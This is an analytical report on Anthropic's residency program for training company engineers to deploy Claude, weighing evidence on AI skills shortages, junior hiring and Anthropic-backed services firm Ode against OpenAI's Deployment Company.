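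An engineer who knows the bank would probably propose the payslip version first. It handles customer data, so it still needs a security review, but the review should be much shorter. The bank could also learn how often the agent makes mistakes before giving it more important work.

Security reviews are the best argument for training a bank's own engineers. About half of a review's questions concern Claude, such as how long Anthropic keeps data, and anyone who reads the contract can answer them. The rest concern the bank, including which systems the agent can reach, which records in them are confidential, who can switch the agent off and how staff will do the work while it is off. An outsider would have to ask the bank's employees for nearly all of those answers.

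An insider may also know a faster way to get Claude approved. Companies can buy Claude from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank that keeps customer data with one of these providers has already vetted that provider and signed a contract with it. Using Claude through the same provider might let the bank skip part of a new review, although it still has to examine what the agent does. An engineer who has worked at the bank for eight years is likely to know which cloud service it has approved and for what.

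Bringing in a consultancy can add to the work. Under the American rule, a consultancy whose engineer can see customer information is also a service provider, so the bank has to check both the consultancy and the AI company. Large banks have usually checked Accenture and Deloitte already, which gives them an advantage over small consultancies.

The consultancies do have the advantage of working with many banks. An engineer at Morgan Stanley might take an agent through review once a year and see only that bank's questions. Someone at Accenture who has done it at ten banks will know which questions usually cause trouble and can have the test results ready in advance. The strongest team for a difficult first project may therefore be a resident from the bank and an experienced consultant, provided that the resident makes the decisions, since the resident will still be there the next year.

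### Novo Nordisk's clinical study reports

Novo Nordisk has published the most striking result of the three customer companies, and it did so before the Academy existed. The Danish drug maker built NovoScribe, a system that uses Claude to draft clinical study reports, the long documents in which a company describes to regulators how it ran a drug trial and what it found. According to Anthropic's customer story, the time needed for a report fell from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

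The figure comes from the customer and appears in the supplier's marketing, and no outside researcher seems to have measured it. Ten weeks of full-time work is about 400 hours, so a drop to ten minutes would make the process 2,400 times as fast. The figure probably compares the time for the whole process with the time for drafting alone. The ten weeks presumably included writing, checking, rewriting and waiting for colleagues to reply. Ten minutes is a plausible time for software to produce a draft, but not for experts to check hundreds of pages that a regulator will rely on.

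The saving could still be large. If specialists needed two weeks to check and correct each draft, the whole process would take two weeks instead of ten, and the company could submit its application two months earlier. That would be valuable to a drug maker because delays in applying postpone sales. To measure the actual saving, we would need to know how long it took to get from the end of a trial to an approved report before and after NovoScribe, and how many errors reviewers found in each period.

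Errors matter more here than at the invented insurer, where sorting a claim wrongly delays it by a few days. If a draft reported 12 cases of a serious side effect when the trial had 21, and a reviewer missed the error, a regulator might approve too high a dose. The engineer could reduce that risk by having ordinary software copy the numbers from the trial's database and having Claude write only the text around them. A reviewer could then concentrate on whether the text describes the numbers fairly.

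Novo Nordisk's engineers built NovoScribe without the residency, so the project isn't evidence that the residency works. If anything, it shows that a customer with good engineers can get Claude into production on its own. Novo Nordisk presumably wants the Academy for its other departments. One team that can automate documents can't redesign the work of a whole drug company, and engineers in manufacturing or safety monitoring may have almost no experience with this kind of work.

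### Who is missing

All eight named employers are large organisations. Anthropic says that boutiques, or small specialist consultancies, are also welcome, and that it wants partners with expertise in many industries. Some small firms may already be among the unnamed "others". But Anthropic seems to use "boutique" loosely. Its July announcement introduced a group of "specialist AI-native and boutique consultancies" that were certifying their staff, and its examples included Ascendion, which has 8,000 engineers, and Wipro, which planned to certify 10,000 people.

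The residency would be a much greater burden for a very small firm than it is for Accenture. A consultancy with ten employees that nominates its best engineer loses a tenth of its staff for the four days and much of that person's attention for the next 12 weeks. If the client project falls through, the firm may have no other client with a suitable project. Anthropic could make this easier by accepting smaller projects from small firms, or by letting two small firms share a place on a joint project.

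Small customer companies may have even less chance of getting an engineer into the Academy. A family-owned manufacturer with 80 employees might benefit greatly from an agent that reads its orders, but it probably has no senior software engineer to nominate. It will have to hire a consultancy or buy finished software. The Academy could still help such a company indirectly if enough small consultancies complete the program to serve clients of that size.

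The named employers all have their roots in North America, Europe or Australia. The Indian firms Infosys and TCS each pledged in July to certify 10,000 people, but Anthropic didn't name either in the first cohorts. The global consultancies employ many engineers in India and could send some of them. Corfield told Millward that he wants the program to reach "Every geography, every industry, every segment". A course in Bengaluru, where 29,000 people were on a waiting list for exams in August, would be an obvious next step.

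No public body is on the list either. Tax offices, hospitals and city governments have plenty of slow paperwork, and their data rules can be as strict as a bank's, so the case for training an insider also applies to them. But they may struggle to meet the entry conditions. A ministry might need months to approve a named Claude project, and its pay may be too low to keep an engineer who has just earned a valuable credential. Accenture's December deal included services for the public sector, so for now a government is more likely to get such an engineer by paying a consultancy.

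Only employers can nominate people, so freelance engineers and experienced engineers who have just lost their jobs can't get in. An engineer who has just lost a job has more free time for training than an Accenture employee and could gain more from the badge.

Anthropic presents Claude Corps, its program for charities, as an investment in workers affected by AI. The program places people in organisations that would never appear on a list like this one. But it is for people near the start of their careers, so a software engineer with 15 years' experience doesn't qualify. That engineer can take Anthropic's free online courses and build something with Claude at home, but the courses can't provide an organisation with real data, a security team and staff who may not want the system.

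## Whether a shortage of skilled people holds back AI in companies

A shortage of skilled people probably does hold back AI in many companies, but there is little evidence that it is the main obstacle or that the Academy will do much to end it. Anthropic's case for the program combines four claims:

1. Companies get much less from AI than it could give them.
2. The main cause is that they lack people with the right skills.
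3. Such people are scarce.
4. Training like the residency can supply them.

Corfield told Millward that the skills gap is "a market problem" rather than one for partners or customers alone. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, companies might get little from AI because their security reviews take five months. In that case, 10,000 more engineers would mostly end up waiting for reviews.

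### What AI could do and what companies use it for

In March 2026 Anthropic compared, for each group of occupations, the share of job tasks that language models could perform in theory, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues, with the share that people were already using Claude for. In computer and mathematical jobs, the theoretical share was 94 percent and the actual share 33 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new study shows AI is nowhere near its theoretical job disruption*. In office and administrative jobs, the theoretical share was 90 percent.

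Part of this gap comes from the method. The measure of actual use covers only Claude, so a programmer who does everything with a competitor's model adds nothing to the 33 percent. Also, some tasks that AI could do aren't worth automating, such as a five-minute form that a clerk fills in twice a year.

Using AI also doesn't guarantee a benefit. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports a survey of Claude users, in which people in the best-paid and worst-paid occupations described the largest productivity gains. The gains came most often from doing new kinds of tasks. But the survey probably missed people who stopped using Claude because they found it useless. An employee's productivity gain may also do little for the company. An analyst who writes a report in two days instead of four saves the company little time if the report then waits three weeks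 for a manager's approval.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) looks more directly at what companies gain from AI. It draws on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude, including law firms, manufacturers and trucking companies. Among the uses with a clear benefit, 55 percent raised the company's output and 19 percent cut its costs, according to 虎嗅网's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese article on the study. These percentages exclude uses without a clear benefit, so they don't show how often AI fails to help. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, also pointed out that the researchers chose the companies for variety and not as a representative sample.

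The interviews contain some of the best support for the claim that companies could get more from AI. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. If so, a company that gives everyone a chatbot and changes nothing else is probably missing much of the benefit.

National statistics are harder to interpret. In February Hu reported that about 70 percent of the American information industry, which includes telecoms, media and publishing, had adopted AI. In July Fortune (2026) quoted Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, as seeing no "significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market". American unemployment stood at 4.2 percent in June. Companies can gain a lot from AI without dismissing anyone, so the lack of a clear effect on employment is weak evidence that they gain little. But widespread use without such an effect is roughly what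 we would expect if most companies had adopted AI without changing much else.

Individual cases suggest that companies could gain much more from AI. OpenAI's Denise Dresser told Hu about a project that freed about 90 percent of account executives' time. Dresser sells such projects, so she presumably picked a good example. Even if the typical gain is a tenth as large, many companies probably haven't reached it.

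### Missing skill and other obstacles

Some direct evidence suggests that skill matters. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for longer were more successful with it, according to Built In's *AI Probably Won’t Take Your Job*. Adjusting for the model, language, country and kind of task changed the gap by no more than a couple of percentage points. But people who do well with Claude are more likely to keep using it, so the long-term users may have been better from the start. A study that followed the same people to see whether they improved would be more convincing. Asking Claude good questions also takes much less skill than getting an agent into production.

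In its launch announcement, Anthropic argued from its customers' experience that a few very skilled people account for an outsized share of the results. That could be true even if skill weren't the main cause, because managers tend to give their best people the most promising projects and the largest budgets. A better test would be whether results improve within a few months when one of these people moves to a department where AI has achieved little. If they do, the department probably lacked skill.

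City AM's *Anthropic*, a news article on the company's research, reports that Anthropic's own economists expect the gap between what AI can do and what companies use it for to last for years. They attribute this to legal constraints, the difficulty of connecting systems and the need for human oversight. A skilled engineer can help with all of these, so it is hard to separate a lack of skill from other causes.

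| Obstacle | What a skilled engineer can do | What only managers can do |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data | Match records and correct errors | Make another department release its data |
| Missing business context | Watch the staff work and ask questions | Settle disagreements about how the work should be done |
| Security rules | Limit the agent's access and prepare for the review | Hire more reviewers |
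| Cost | Use a cheaper model for simple requests | Approve the budget |
| Unclear goals | Propose a goal and a way to measure it | Decide which goal matters most |

Surveys that ask managers for their biggest obstacle can therefore mislead. The head of claims at the invented insurer might well answer "poor data", because its three systems identify customers differently. But a good engineer could match the records in a week, so the insurer's real problem would be the lack of one. A manager at another company might answer "skills" when its engineers are good but aren't allowed to see the data.

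Cost is the obstacle least related to skill. CRN reported in August that the average price per million tokens across an index of 22 AI models had almost doubled in a year. An agent that works for hours can use a lot of tokens, so some companies may limit their agents to save money. Unclear goals also seem to be common. Olzak of Trace3 told CRN that customers who have a few forward deployed engineers will still need help deciding what to use AI for. His firm sells that help, but the residency also teaches this work.

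The interviews at the 58 companies suggest that some employees hide how much time AI saves them, an obstacle engineers can do very little about. One executive found that employees were hiding ten hours a week because they wanted to spend the time walking their dogs. According to 虎嗅网, only 7 percent of the uses with a clear benefit helped employees directly, and 1 percent gave them more rest. Employees who expect a good idea to bring them more work have reason to keep it to themselves. They might also show a forward deployed engineer the slow version of their job. A company could change this by letting staff keep some of the time they save.

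Other interviews support Anthropic's view. At some companies, heavy users of Claude sent colleagues long AI-written documents that took seconds to produce but much longer to understand, such as seven pages of instructions for the IT department. One chief investment officer found that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions. These people had access to AI and were enthusiastic about it, but lacked the judgement to use it well. So giving everyone Claude isn't enough, but that doesn't mean every department needs a Frontier Deployed Engineer. An afternoon's training on when to send an AI-written document might have prevented the seven pages of instructions.

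### A real shortage or just many job adverts

Economists usually speak of a shortage when employers can't fill jobs at the pay they offer. Two signs are that vacancies stay open longer than those for similar jobs, and that pay rises faster than elsewhere. If the number of job adverts triples but employers still fill every post within two weeks, demand has grown without causing a shortage.

The best-known figure on forward deployed engineers comes from LinkedIn, which found that demand for them and for people in similar roles rose 42-fold from 2023 to 2025, according to Hu. LinkedIn also found, Hu reports, that employers created only about 9,000 such roles worldwide. If the 9,000 refers to 2025 alone, employers would have created only about 210 in 2023, so these roles could grow 42-fold and still be rare. Some of the growth may also come from employers giving old jobs new titles.

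The Academy's target of 10,000 engineers is larger than LinkedIn's global count. The two aren't directly comparable, because most residents will stay with their employers and may never hold a job with that title. But if Anthropic meets its target and even a third of the engineers look for such a job, more than 3,000 people would compete in a fairly small market.

More recent figures have the same weakness. Draup's count of openings at five consulting firms measures demand but doesn't show how long the openings lasted. Anthropic could provide better evidence by publishing how many weeks it takes to hire a forward deployed engineer, compared with other senior engineers.

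In February, OpenAI advertised base salaries of up to $325,000 for these engineers and Anthropic up to $400,000, and shares could take the total well above $500,000. These salaries may reflect the employer more than the job, because AI companies pay most of their senior engineers very well. They are also the top of the range at two of the richest employers in the field, and a bank in Sydney may pay much less. To test for a shortage, we would need to know how quickly pay for these engineers had risen.

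The available figures on pay growth are much less dramatic. Hu reported that wages in the tenth of American industries most exposed to AI had risen 8.5 percent since late 2022, compared with an average of 7.5 percent. A difference of one percentage point over about three years does not suggest that employers are desperate for workers. But the figure covers everyone in those industries, including receptionists and accountants, so a few thousand engineers could easily have received large raises without changing it much.

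Some evidence suggests there isn't a shortage. The number of unemployed people from the American information industry rose by about 75 percent from 2022, according to the same article. Many of them worked in media or publishing and couldn't do this job, but some are probably experienced engineers. Employers who couldn't find anyone would have good reason to retrain those engineers. The residency can't help unemployed engineers, because only an employer can nominate someone.

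Corfield told CRN about the 29,000 people on the waiting list in Bengaluru as evidence of demand for Claude skills. But they were waiting to get certified, so the list is better evidence of how many people want to supply those skills. If most of them pass, people with a basic certification won't be scarce for long.

People who have put several agents into production are probably scarce, because companies have been doing it for such a short time. Corfield told CRN that the workforce "barely exists today", which would also have been true of web developers in 1995. That kind of scarcity eases as people get practice, and a training program can speed this up. Anthropic's claim is therefore plausible for experienced people, but we would need figures on vacancies and pay growth to know how serious the shortage is.

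### Moving senior engineers to new work

The residency accepts only senior engineers, so it doesn't directly increase their number. Suppose a bank sends the engineer who looks after its payment system. The bank gains someone who can deploy Claude but now needs someone else to look after payments. If it hires that person from another bank, the other bank then has a job to fill.

This can still be worthwhile, because deploying an agent may be more valuable than the engineer's old work, and agents may be able to take over some of that work. The bank could also promote a less experienced engineer to the payment job and hire a beginner to replace that person, in which case the residency would indirectly add an engineer to the profession. That depends on whether companies still hire beginners.

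Many companies seem to be hiring fewer young people. Anthropic's research found that the rate at which Americans aged 22 to 25 started jobs in occupations exposed to AI fell by about half a percentage point, or 14 percent, after ChatGPT's release, according to the website stateofai.pages.dev. The rate did not fall similarly for people over 25. The researchers called the result "barely statistically significant", so it could be partly chance. Higher interest rates, which made technology companies cut back generally, could also have affected young applicants most.

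In the 58-company study, about two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two had eliminated jobs and dismissed people. Nine had cut back on outside contractors for work such as software development and customer service. These are employers' own explanations, and some may cite AI because it sounds better than poor sales. But the pattern fits the figures on young people, because cutting hiring without dismissing anyone mostly affects people who don't have a job yet.

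Employment in the tenth of American sectors most exposed to AI has fallen by 1 percent since late 2022, while total employment has grown by about 2.5 percent, according to Dallas Fed research that Hu cites. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) notes that Amodei has warned of a far larger loss, half of all entry-level white-collar jobs.

Fewer American students are also enrolling in computer science. This could worsen a later shortage of senior engineers, but it can't explain one in 2026, because a student who starts a degree now will probably need until the mid-2030s to become a senior engineer. IO+, a Dutch technology news site, argues that companies without entry-level jobs may run out of experienced people within a decade. That seems right if companies still need as many senior engineers by then, which is far from certain. Any single company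 can easily ignore this risk, since it can hope that its competitors will train the beginners.

So the Academy draws on a supply of experienced engineers that employers may not be replenishing. Other programs do more for beginners. In May Salesforce, a partner of Anthropic, announced plans to recruit 1,000 early-career people as "AI builders", according to IT之家. Cabili (2026) reported in *Anthropic is committing $150 million to place AI fellows inside U.S. nonprofits* that Anthropic's own Claude Corps takes 1,000 early-career workers. By the end of 2027, neither program will have produced many people who can lead a bank's deployment, but both bring new people into the field.

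At one of the law firms Anthropic interviewed, Claude now writes first drafts that junior lawyers used to write. The firm has junior and senior lawyers review these drafts together so that the juniors still build judgement. The Academy could do something similar by asking each employer to assign a junior engineer to the resident's project. The junior wouldn't need a place on the four-day course, so this would cost Anthropic almost nothing. After 12 weeks, the employer would have a second person who had seen an agent fail its tests and knew how the team fixed it.

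### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic's October 2026 study of its own workforce is useful because the company has plenty of people who know Claude. If a lack of skill were the only thing holding companies back, Anthropic should have very few obstacles left. Wilmers and colleagues used employment records, logs of AI use, staff surveys, calendars, messages and interviewers' scorecards, and interviewed 17 employees.

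From early 2025 to mid-2026, juniors fell from 27 to 9 percent of Anthropic's new technical hires and from 21 to 14 percent of its technical staff. In other departments, they remained about a quarter of both hires and staff, according to 박정환's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary. This makes it less likely that Anthropic had simply become choosier about everyone. In an April survey, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers also said they were hiring less because of AI.

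These figures are shares, and the company tripled in size in a year. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) notes that technical staff also fell from 61 to 56 percent of all staff. With the same changes, a company that grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people would have gone from about 130 junior technical staff to about 235. So Anthropic may well employ more juniors than before, even though a junior applicant now competes for a much smaller share of the jobs.

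The study also tried to measure how agents affect engineers' output. It compared 192 engineers who had started using agents with 74 who hadn't, counting someone as a user from the first month with at least five agent sessions. It measured how each person's output changed and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Engineers produced much more code after they started using agents. Agent-written code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later than code the same person wrote by hand in the same month and the same part of the codebase.

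The comparison is fairly careful, but engineers chose when to start using an agent. Someone about to begin a big coding project has a good reason to try one that month, and would have written more code anyway. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that more code isn't necessarily better.

People's time seems to limit the agents at Anthropic. By August, the research teams' agents were working 19 hours for every hour the staff worked, compared with six across the company. Yet agents spent about 80 percent of session time waiting for a person to reply, according to 박정환. Managing agents, which includes writing instructions for them and building tools to monitor them, rose from 10 to 22 percent of employees' work with Claude. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the median employee also spent 20 percent more time in meetings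 than a year earlier.

Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their working week, or 20 hours, to read everything their agents write. At the reading speed the researchers assumed, 250 words a minute, that comes to 300,000 words a week, or about three long novels. Employees don't have time to read that much at work, so they have to decide what to check and what to trust.

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An agent that waits overnight for an answer costs very little, so the 80 percent may not be much of a problem. But a company that solves its skills problem should expect to reach this limit next. More Frontier Deployed Engineers would help a little, because they add people who can check agents' work, but they would also build more agents that need checking.

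Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy, but it is an unusual company. It makes the AI it uses, does most of its work on computers, and has two to four times the revenue per employee that Google and Meta had at the same age. It also has no 40-year-old software, such as an insurer's claims system. A hospital or an insurer could hire equally good engineers and still change much more slowly.

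Outside researchers questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays a Guardian article. The Guardian wrote that Anthropic could go public as soon as November, and a company about to sell shares benefits if investors believe its product can do the work of many employees. But Anthropic also published the uncomfortable finding that none of its measures to protect staff directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

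Other companies can probably learn more from the direction of the changes than from how large they were. The 58 customers also reported hiring less, but this isn't independent confirmation because the same economists led both studies and all the companies use Claude. A software company could reasonably expect its junior hiring to shift as Anthropic's did, but the study is little help in predicting whether or when the same will happen at a factory or a hospital.

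### How long the scarcity could last

As agents write more of the code, each engineer can take on more projects. At the invented insurer, the coding would go faster, but the three days beside the staff and the four-week trial would take as long as before. Much of that trial is waiting, so the engineer could start a second project in the meantime. If every engineer handled three projects instead of one, 10,000 engineers could do the work of 30,000. But companies might attempt more projects if each one cost less, and the shortage would then last longer.

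People who aren't engineers have also begun to build software. A former airport operations manager in the 58-company study used AI to build vehicle-tracking software. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, made a program that monitors filtration rates. At Anthropic, an administrative assistant built an agent that manages schedules and sorts email, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

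But someone has to maintain such software. The operations director of a large law firm considered building a recruitment dashboard this way but gave up after working out what it would involve. Small tools that only their maker uses may soon need no engineer, but an agent that sorts 1,000 insurance claims a day still needs someone responsible for it.

People are also gaining experience outside the Academy. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with it. Over 12 weeks, that is 240 hours of practice, compared with 32 hours in the residency's course. The practice is in writing software rather than in persuading a claims department to adopt AI, but it should make people who can build agents much easier to find.

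Judgement may remain scarce for longer. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company was hiring more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. When one person directs many agents, their choice of what to build determines whether a much larger amount of work is useful or wasted. Clark was talking about an AI company, but the same reasoning applies to an engineer at an insurer deciding whether to use AI to sort claims or summarise them.

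Dresser expects the need for forward deployed engineers to be temporary, because customers will learn to manage without them. If that happens within two or three years, an engineer trained in early 2027 would be worth considerably more to an employer than one trained in December 2027. Anthropic would then have good reason to train as many as it can early on. But it is most likely to make mistakes with its early groups, and the final assessment wasn't ready when the first residents started.

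## Training other companies' engineers or employing them

An AI company has three ways to supply the engineering skill that companies need to deploy AI. It can employ forward deployed engineers and send them to customers, fund a separate services company that employs them, or train engineers who already work for its partners and customers. Anthropic does all three, and each takes time from its own engineers, so those who mentor residents have less time to build systems for customers.

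### Ode, the services company Anthropic helped to found

Anthropic announced its services company on 4 May 2026, five months before the Academy. The other founders were the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs, according to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026). Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Sequoia Capital and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, also invested. In July Hellman & Friedman (2026) announced the company's name, Ode with Anthropic, and listed Goldman Sachs as an investor instead of a founder, without explaining the change.

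The commitments come to $1.5 billion, according to *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios* (Millward, 2026). Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Hellman & Friedman's includes a total. Commitments are promises of money, so Ode may have spent only a small part of that amount.

Ode works for mid-sized companies, such as community banks, manufacturers and regional health systems. Anthropic says these companies lack the staff to build and run advanced AI systems, so many would struggle to nominate a senior engineer for the residency. Anthropic gives the example of a group of doctors' practices where clinicians spend hours a day on records, billing codes and requests for insurers' approval. Ode's engineers would start by meeting the clinicians and IT staff.

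The backers can also bring clients to Ode. Anthropic (2026) and the other founders say in a joint press release that Ode will benefit from their network of hundreds of companies. If an investment firm that backs Ode also owns a manufacturer that hires it, the firm could gain from both Ode's fee and any extra profit the agent brings the manufacturer. But a company may find it hard to refuse a supplier its owner has invested in, so the number of clients is weak evidence that Ode does good work.

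Ode got most of its first engineers by buying other firms. In May it acquired Fractional AI, a startup founded in 2024, whose founders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, now run Ode. In August it bought Casper Studios. Morrison Foerster, the seller's law firm, confirms the deal in *MoFo Advises Casper Studios on Acquisition by Ode with Anthropic* (2026). *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios* (Dina, 2026) reports that Ode didn't disclose the price.

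Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026) reports that Ode had several dozen clients by November. AI agents write the French site's articles, so the details deserve some caution. The article says most clients pay a fixed fee and own the resulting software, which they can keep using or resell without paying royalties. Fewer than 10 percent pay bonuses tied to results, a share Ode wants to increase.

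One client, LogicGate, makes software for managing risk and compliance. It paid a few million dollars for an agent that helps set up new customers, and setup time fell from 120 days to 90 or less. LogicGate also sells the agent to other companies, which may justify the price more than the time saved. If Ode had charged by results instead, the two companies would have had to agree on how much of the drop was due to the agent and how much to other causes, such as a run of simpler customers.

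### OpenAI's Deployment Company

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar but larger business, the OpenAI Deployment Company, a week after Anthropic's announcement. It started with more than $4 billion and 19 partners, led by the investment firm TPG. OpenAI holds a majority stake and controls the company. Anthropic describes Ode as a standalone company and doesn't appear to have published the size of its stake.

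OpenAI also started by agreeing to buy a consultancy, Tomoro, which had about 150 forward deployed engineers and other deployment staff and had built AI systems for the supermarket chain Tesco and the airline Virgin Atlantic. The purchase still needed regulatory approval. In July, OpenAI's Deployment Company agreed to buy a second firm, Northslope, which would give it hundreds of forward deployed engineers in total, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026).

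*全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司”*, 赵's Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says Tomoro's engineers had already joined, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have confirmed that the purchase closed. The Deployment Company had $4 billion, but according to the same article it was still choosing its first clients and planned to borrow some of OpenAI's in-house engineers.

Both ventures need more people than they have gained through acquisitions. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that AI companies and investment firms were still working out how to hire enough engineers for the ventures and how to charge clients.

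### How the three approaches compare

| | Employing engineers | Funding a services company | Training other companies' engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once an engineer is free | Fast if it can buy existing firms | Slow; first badges in early 2027 |
| Main cost | Salaries | Investors' capital, then clients' fees | Teaching, mentoring and residents' time |
| Knowledge of the client's systems at the start | Little | Little | A lot for a customer's own engineer, little for a consultant |
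| Who keeps the knowledge | The AI company, and the client after a good handover | The services company, and the client after a good handover | The engineer's employer, until the engineer leaves |
| Clients served | Probably hundreds a year | Dozens so far at Ode | Possibly thousands, mostly through consultancies |

Experienced engineers can be much faster when a client's team is stuck. The Spanish bank BBVA had spent months on a tool for analysing credit risk when an OpenAI engineer joined. 赵 reports that the engineer proposed a new design, in which some agents check the work of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60 percent to 80 percent. The bank's staff knew their data far better than the engineer did but hadn't known how to build this kind of system.

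BBVA is a founding partner of the Deployment Company, so it has an interest in telling this story. A credit tool that is wrong one time in five also needs careful human checking. But the case is a fair challenge to Corfield's argument for relying on insiders. The residency addresses this by teaching insiders the method and giving them an Anthropic engineer to ask. This training would have helped BBVA only if someone on the team had taken the course before the months of unsuccessful work.

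Buying a consultancy gets the buyer engineers quickly but does little to relieve a shortage of them. Casper Studios' staff were already deploying Claude for clients before Ode bought the firm, so the purchase didn't increase the number of people who can do this work. Training a senior engineer at Novo Nordisk to deploy agents does increase it.

Ode's $1.5 billion is 15 times the Academy's budget, but the sums are hard to compare directly. Ode's investors expect to earn their money back from clients' fees, whereas Anthropic will simply spend the $100 million unless employers pay for places. Comparing the cost of a single project is more useful.

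If an AI company sent three engineers to a client for six months, the team would cost about $825,000, assuming each engineer costs their employer $2,500 a day, which is a rough guess. A resident who earns $200,000 a year costs about $59,000 over the course and the 12 weeks, including Anthropic's $10,000. That is a fourteenth as much, but it pays for one person, who is still learning, for half as long, and it leaves out the cost of any colleagues who help. A company with one urgent and difficult project might sensibly pay for the experts. If it has 20 modest projects to do over the next three years, training a few of its own people looks much cheaper.

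The knowledge also tends to stay with whoever did the work. LogicGate owns its agent's code, but if only Ode's engineers understand it, LogicGate will need them whenever the agent has to change. Anthropic promised in its announcement that the services company will support customers over the long term. A client might welcome that, but a firm that earns money from support has less reason to teach the client to manage alone. A good contract could require Ode to train a named employee of the client, and let the client withhold part of the fee until that person has changed the system without help.

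An AI company's own engineers can also teach its customers. Fran Martínez López, who leads the overhaul of risk management at BBVA, recalled OpenAI's people explaining how to build a tool for that work, and the bank's team can presumably reuse the design. Teaching of this kind is the Academy's main purpose rather than a side effect.

The clearest advantage of training other companies' engineers is that it can reach more clients. OpenAI usually places one to five engineers with each client for months to years, according to Colin Jarvis, who runs its in-house program. With 300 engineers working in teams of three on six-month projects, OpenAI could serve 200 clients a year, fewer than one in 5,000 of the more than one million businesses that use its products. If 10,000 Frontier Deployed Engineers each led two projects a year, they would complete 20,000, though many would be for the same few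 large employers.

Salesforce plans to employ engineers in a different way, by recruiting 1,000 early-career people as "AI builders." If each cost $150,000 a year in pay and benefits, Salesforce would spend $150 million a year, more than Anthropic has committed to the Academy in total. Beginners also need supervision. If one experienced engineer supervised every four recruits, Salesforce would need 250 experienced engineers, and Anthropic and OpenAI are trying to hire the same kind of people. The plan could still be a good investment if most of the recruits stay for several years.

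### When an AI company competes with its partners

Ode does the same kind of work as the consultancies that sell Claude projects. *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (Lichtenberg, 2026) described it as putting Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms. Anthropic presents Ode as an addition to those firms. In the May announcement, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, said demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model". According to the announcement, partners such as Accenture and Deloitte will serve the largest companies, and Ode will serve mid-sized ones.

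If that division holds, Accenture has little to fear. Small consultancies have more reason to worry, because mid-sized companies are their natural clients. Anthropic is inviting the same small firms to send engineers to the residency.

Suppose a regional bank asks Anthropic who could build an agent to check its loan documents. Anthropic could recommend Ode or a small partner that has done this several times. Anthropic earns money from the bank's use of Claude either way, but with Ode it would presumably also share in the project's profit. So it has a financial reason to recommend Ode even when the partner would do the job better, and the bank might never learn that it had another option.

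Partners can also ask Anthropic's engineers for help with live customer deals, which may reveal who the client is, what it wants and what the partner plans to charge. Anthropic's engineers also work inside Ode. There's no evidence that anyone has passed on a partner's plans, but a partner that lost a client to Ode would find it very hard to check whether this had happened. Ode belongs to the Claude Partner Network, so Anthropic writes the network's rules for both a company it helped to found and that company's competitors.

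The Academy could add to the problem, because Ode is hiring engineers and the badge will help it find good ones. A small consultancy could send its best engineer to the residency, only for Ode to offer that engineer a better salary. Anthropic could reassure partners by publishing how it decides whom to recommend, barring engineers who have helped a partner from working on Ode's competing bids, and asking Ode not to recruit residents for a year. The last measure would protect employers at the expense of engineers who might want to work at Ode.

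In his August interview with CRN, Corfield replied that such investments don't take work away from partners. Anthropic has a small staff, he said, and "our goal is very much scaling through the partners". Anthropic's spending supports his claim. It spent $2.7 billion on channel partners in the first half of 2026, much more than investors have committed to Ode in total, so it would make little sense to drive those partners away.

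But the argument about head count is weaker for Ode than for Anthropic. Ode has its own staff and capital, and has already grown twice by buying firms. Anthropic could also depend on its partners as a group while Ode takes clients from a few of them. Accenture's growth wouldn't help a small consultancy that lost its two best clients to Ode.

Trace3's Tony Olzak welcomes the AI companies' teams. He told CRN that they are "a demand driver" for partners, because they help a customer build a first system and the customer then needs help with many more. He also thinks that Trace3 can combine products from several suppliers, and that firms like his were arguably doing forward deployed engineering before the AI companies were.

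This is plausible when the AI company's engineers build one system and leave, but less convincing if they stay for years, as Ode intends. Apollo's funds bought Olzak's employer, Trace3, in 2025, and Apollo also backs Ode, so it can profit whichever of the two wins a project. An independent consultancy of the same size might be more worried about the competition.

Casper Studios' history fits both views. Casper became a Select partner in June and worked alongside Ode for Sphera, a maker of operational software. Ode built a custom internal tool, and Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. Ode says the two companies cut the bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70 percent, though it is unclear how they measured this. Ode's presence did coincide with work for a partner, as Olzak would predict, but Ode then bought Casper. The sale may have been excellent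 for Casper's owners, but other small partners now compete with a larger Ode.

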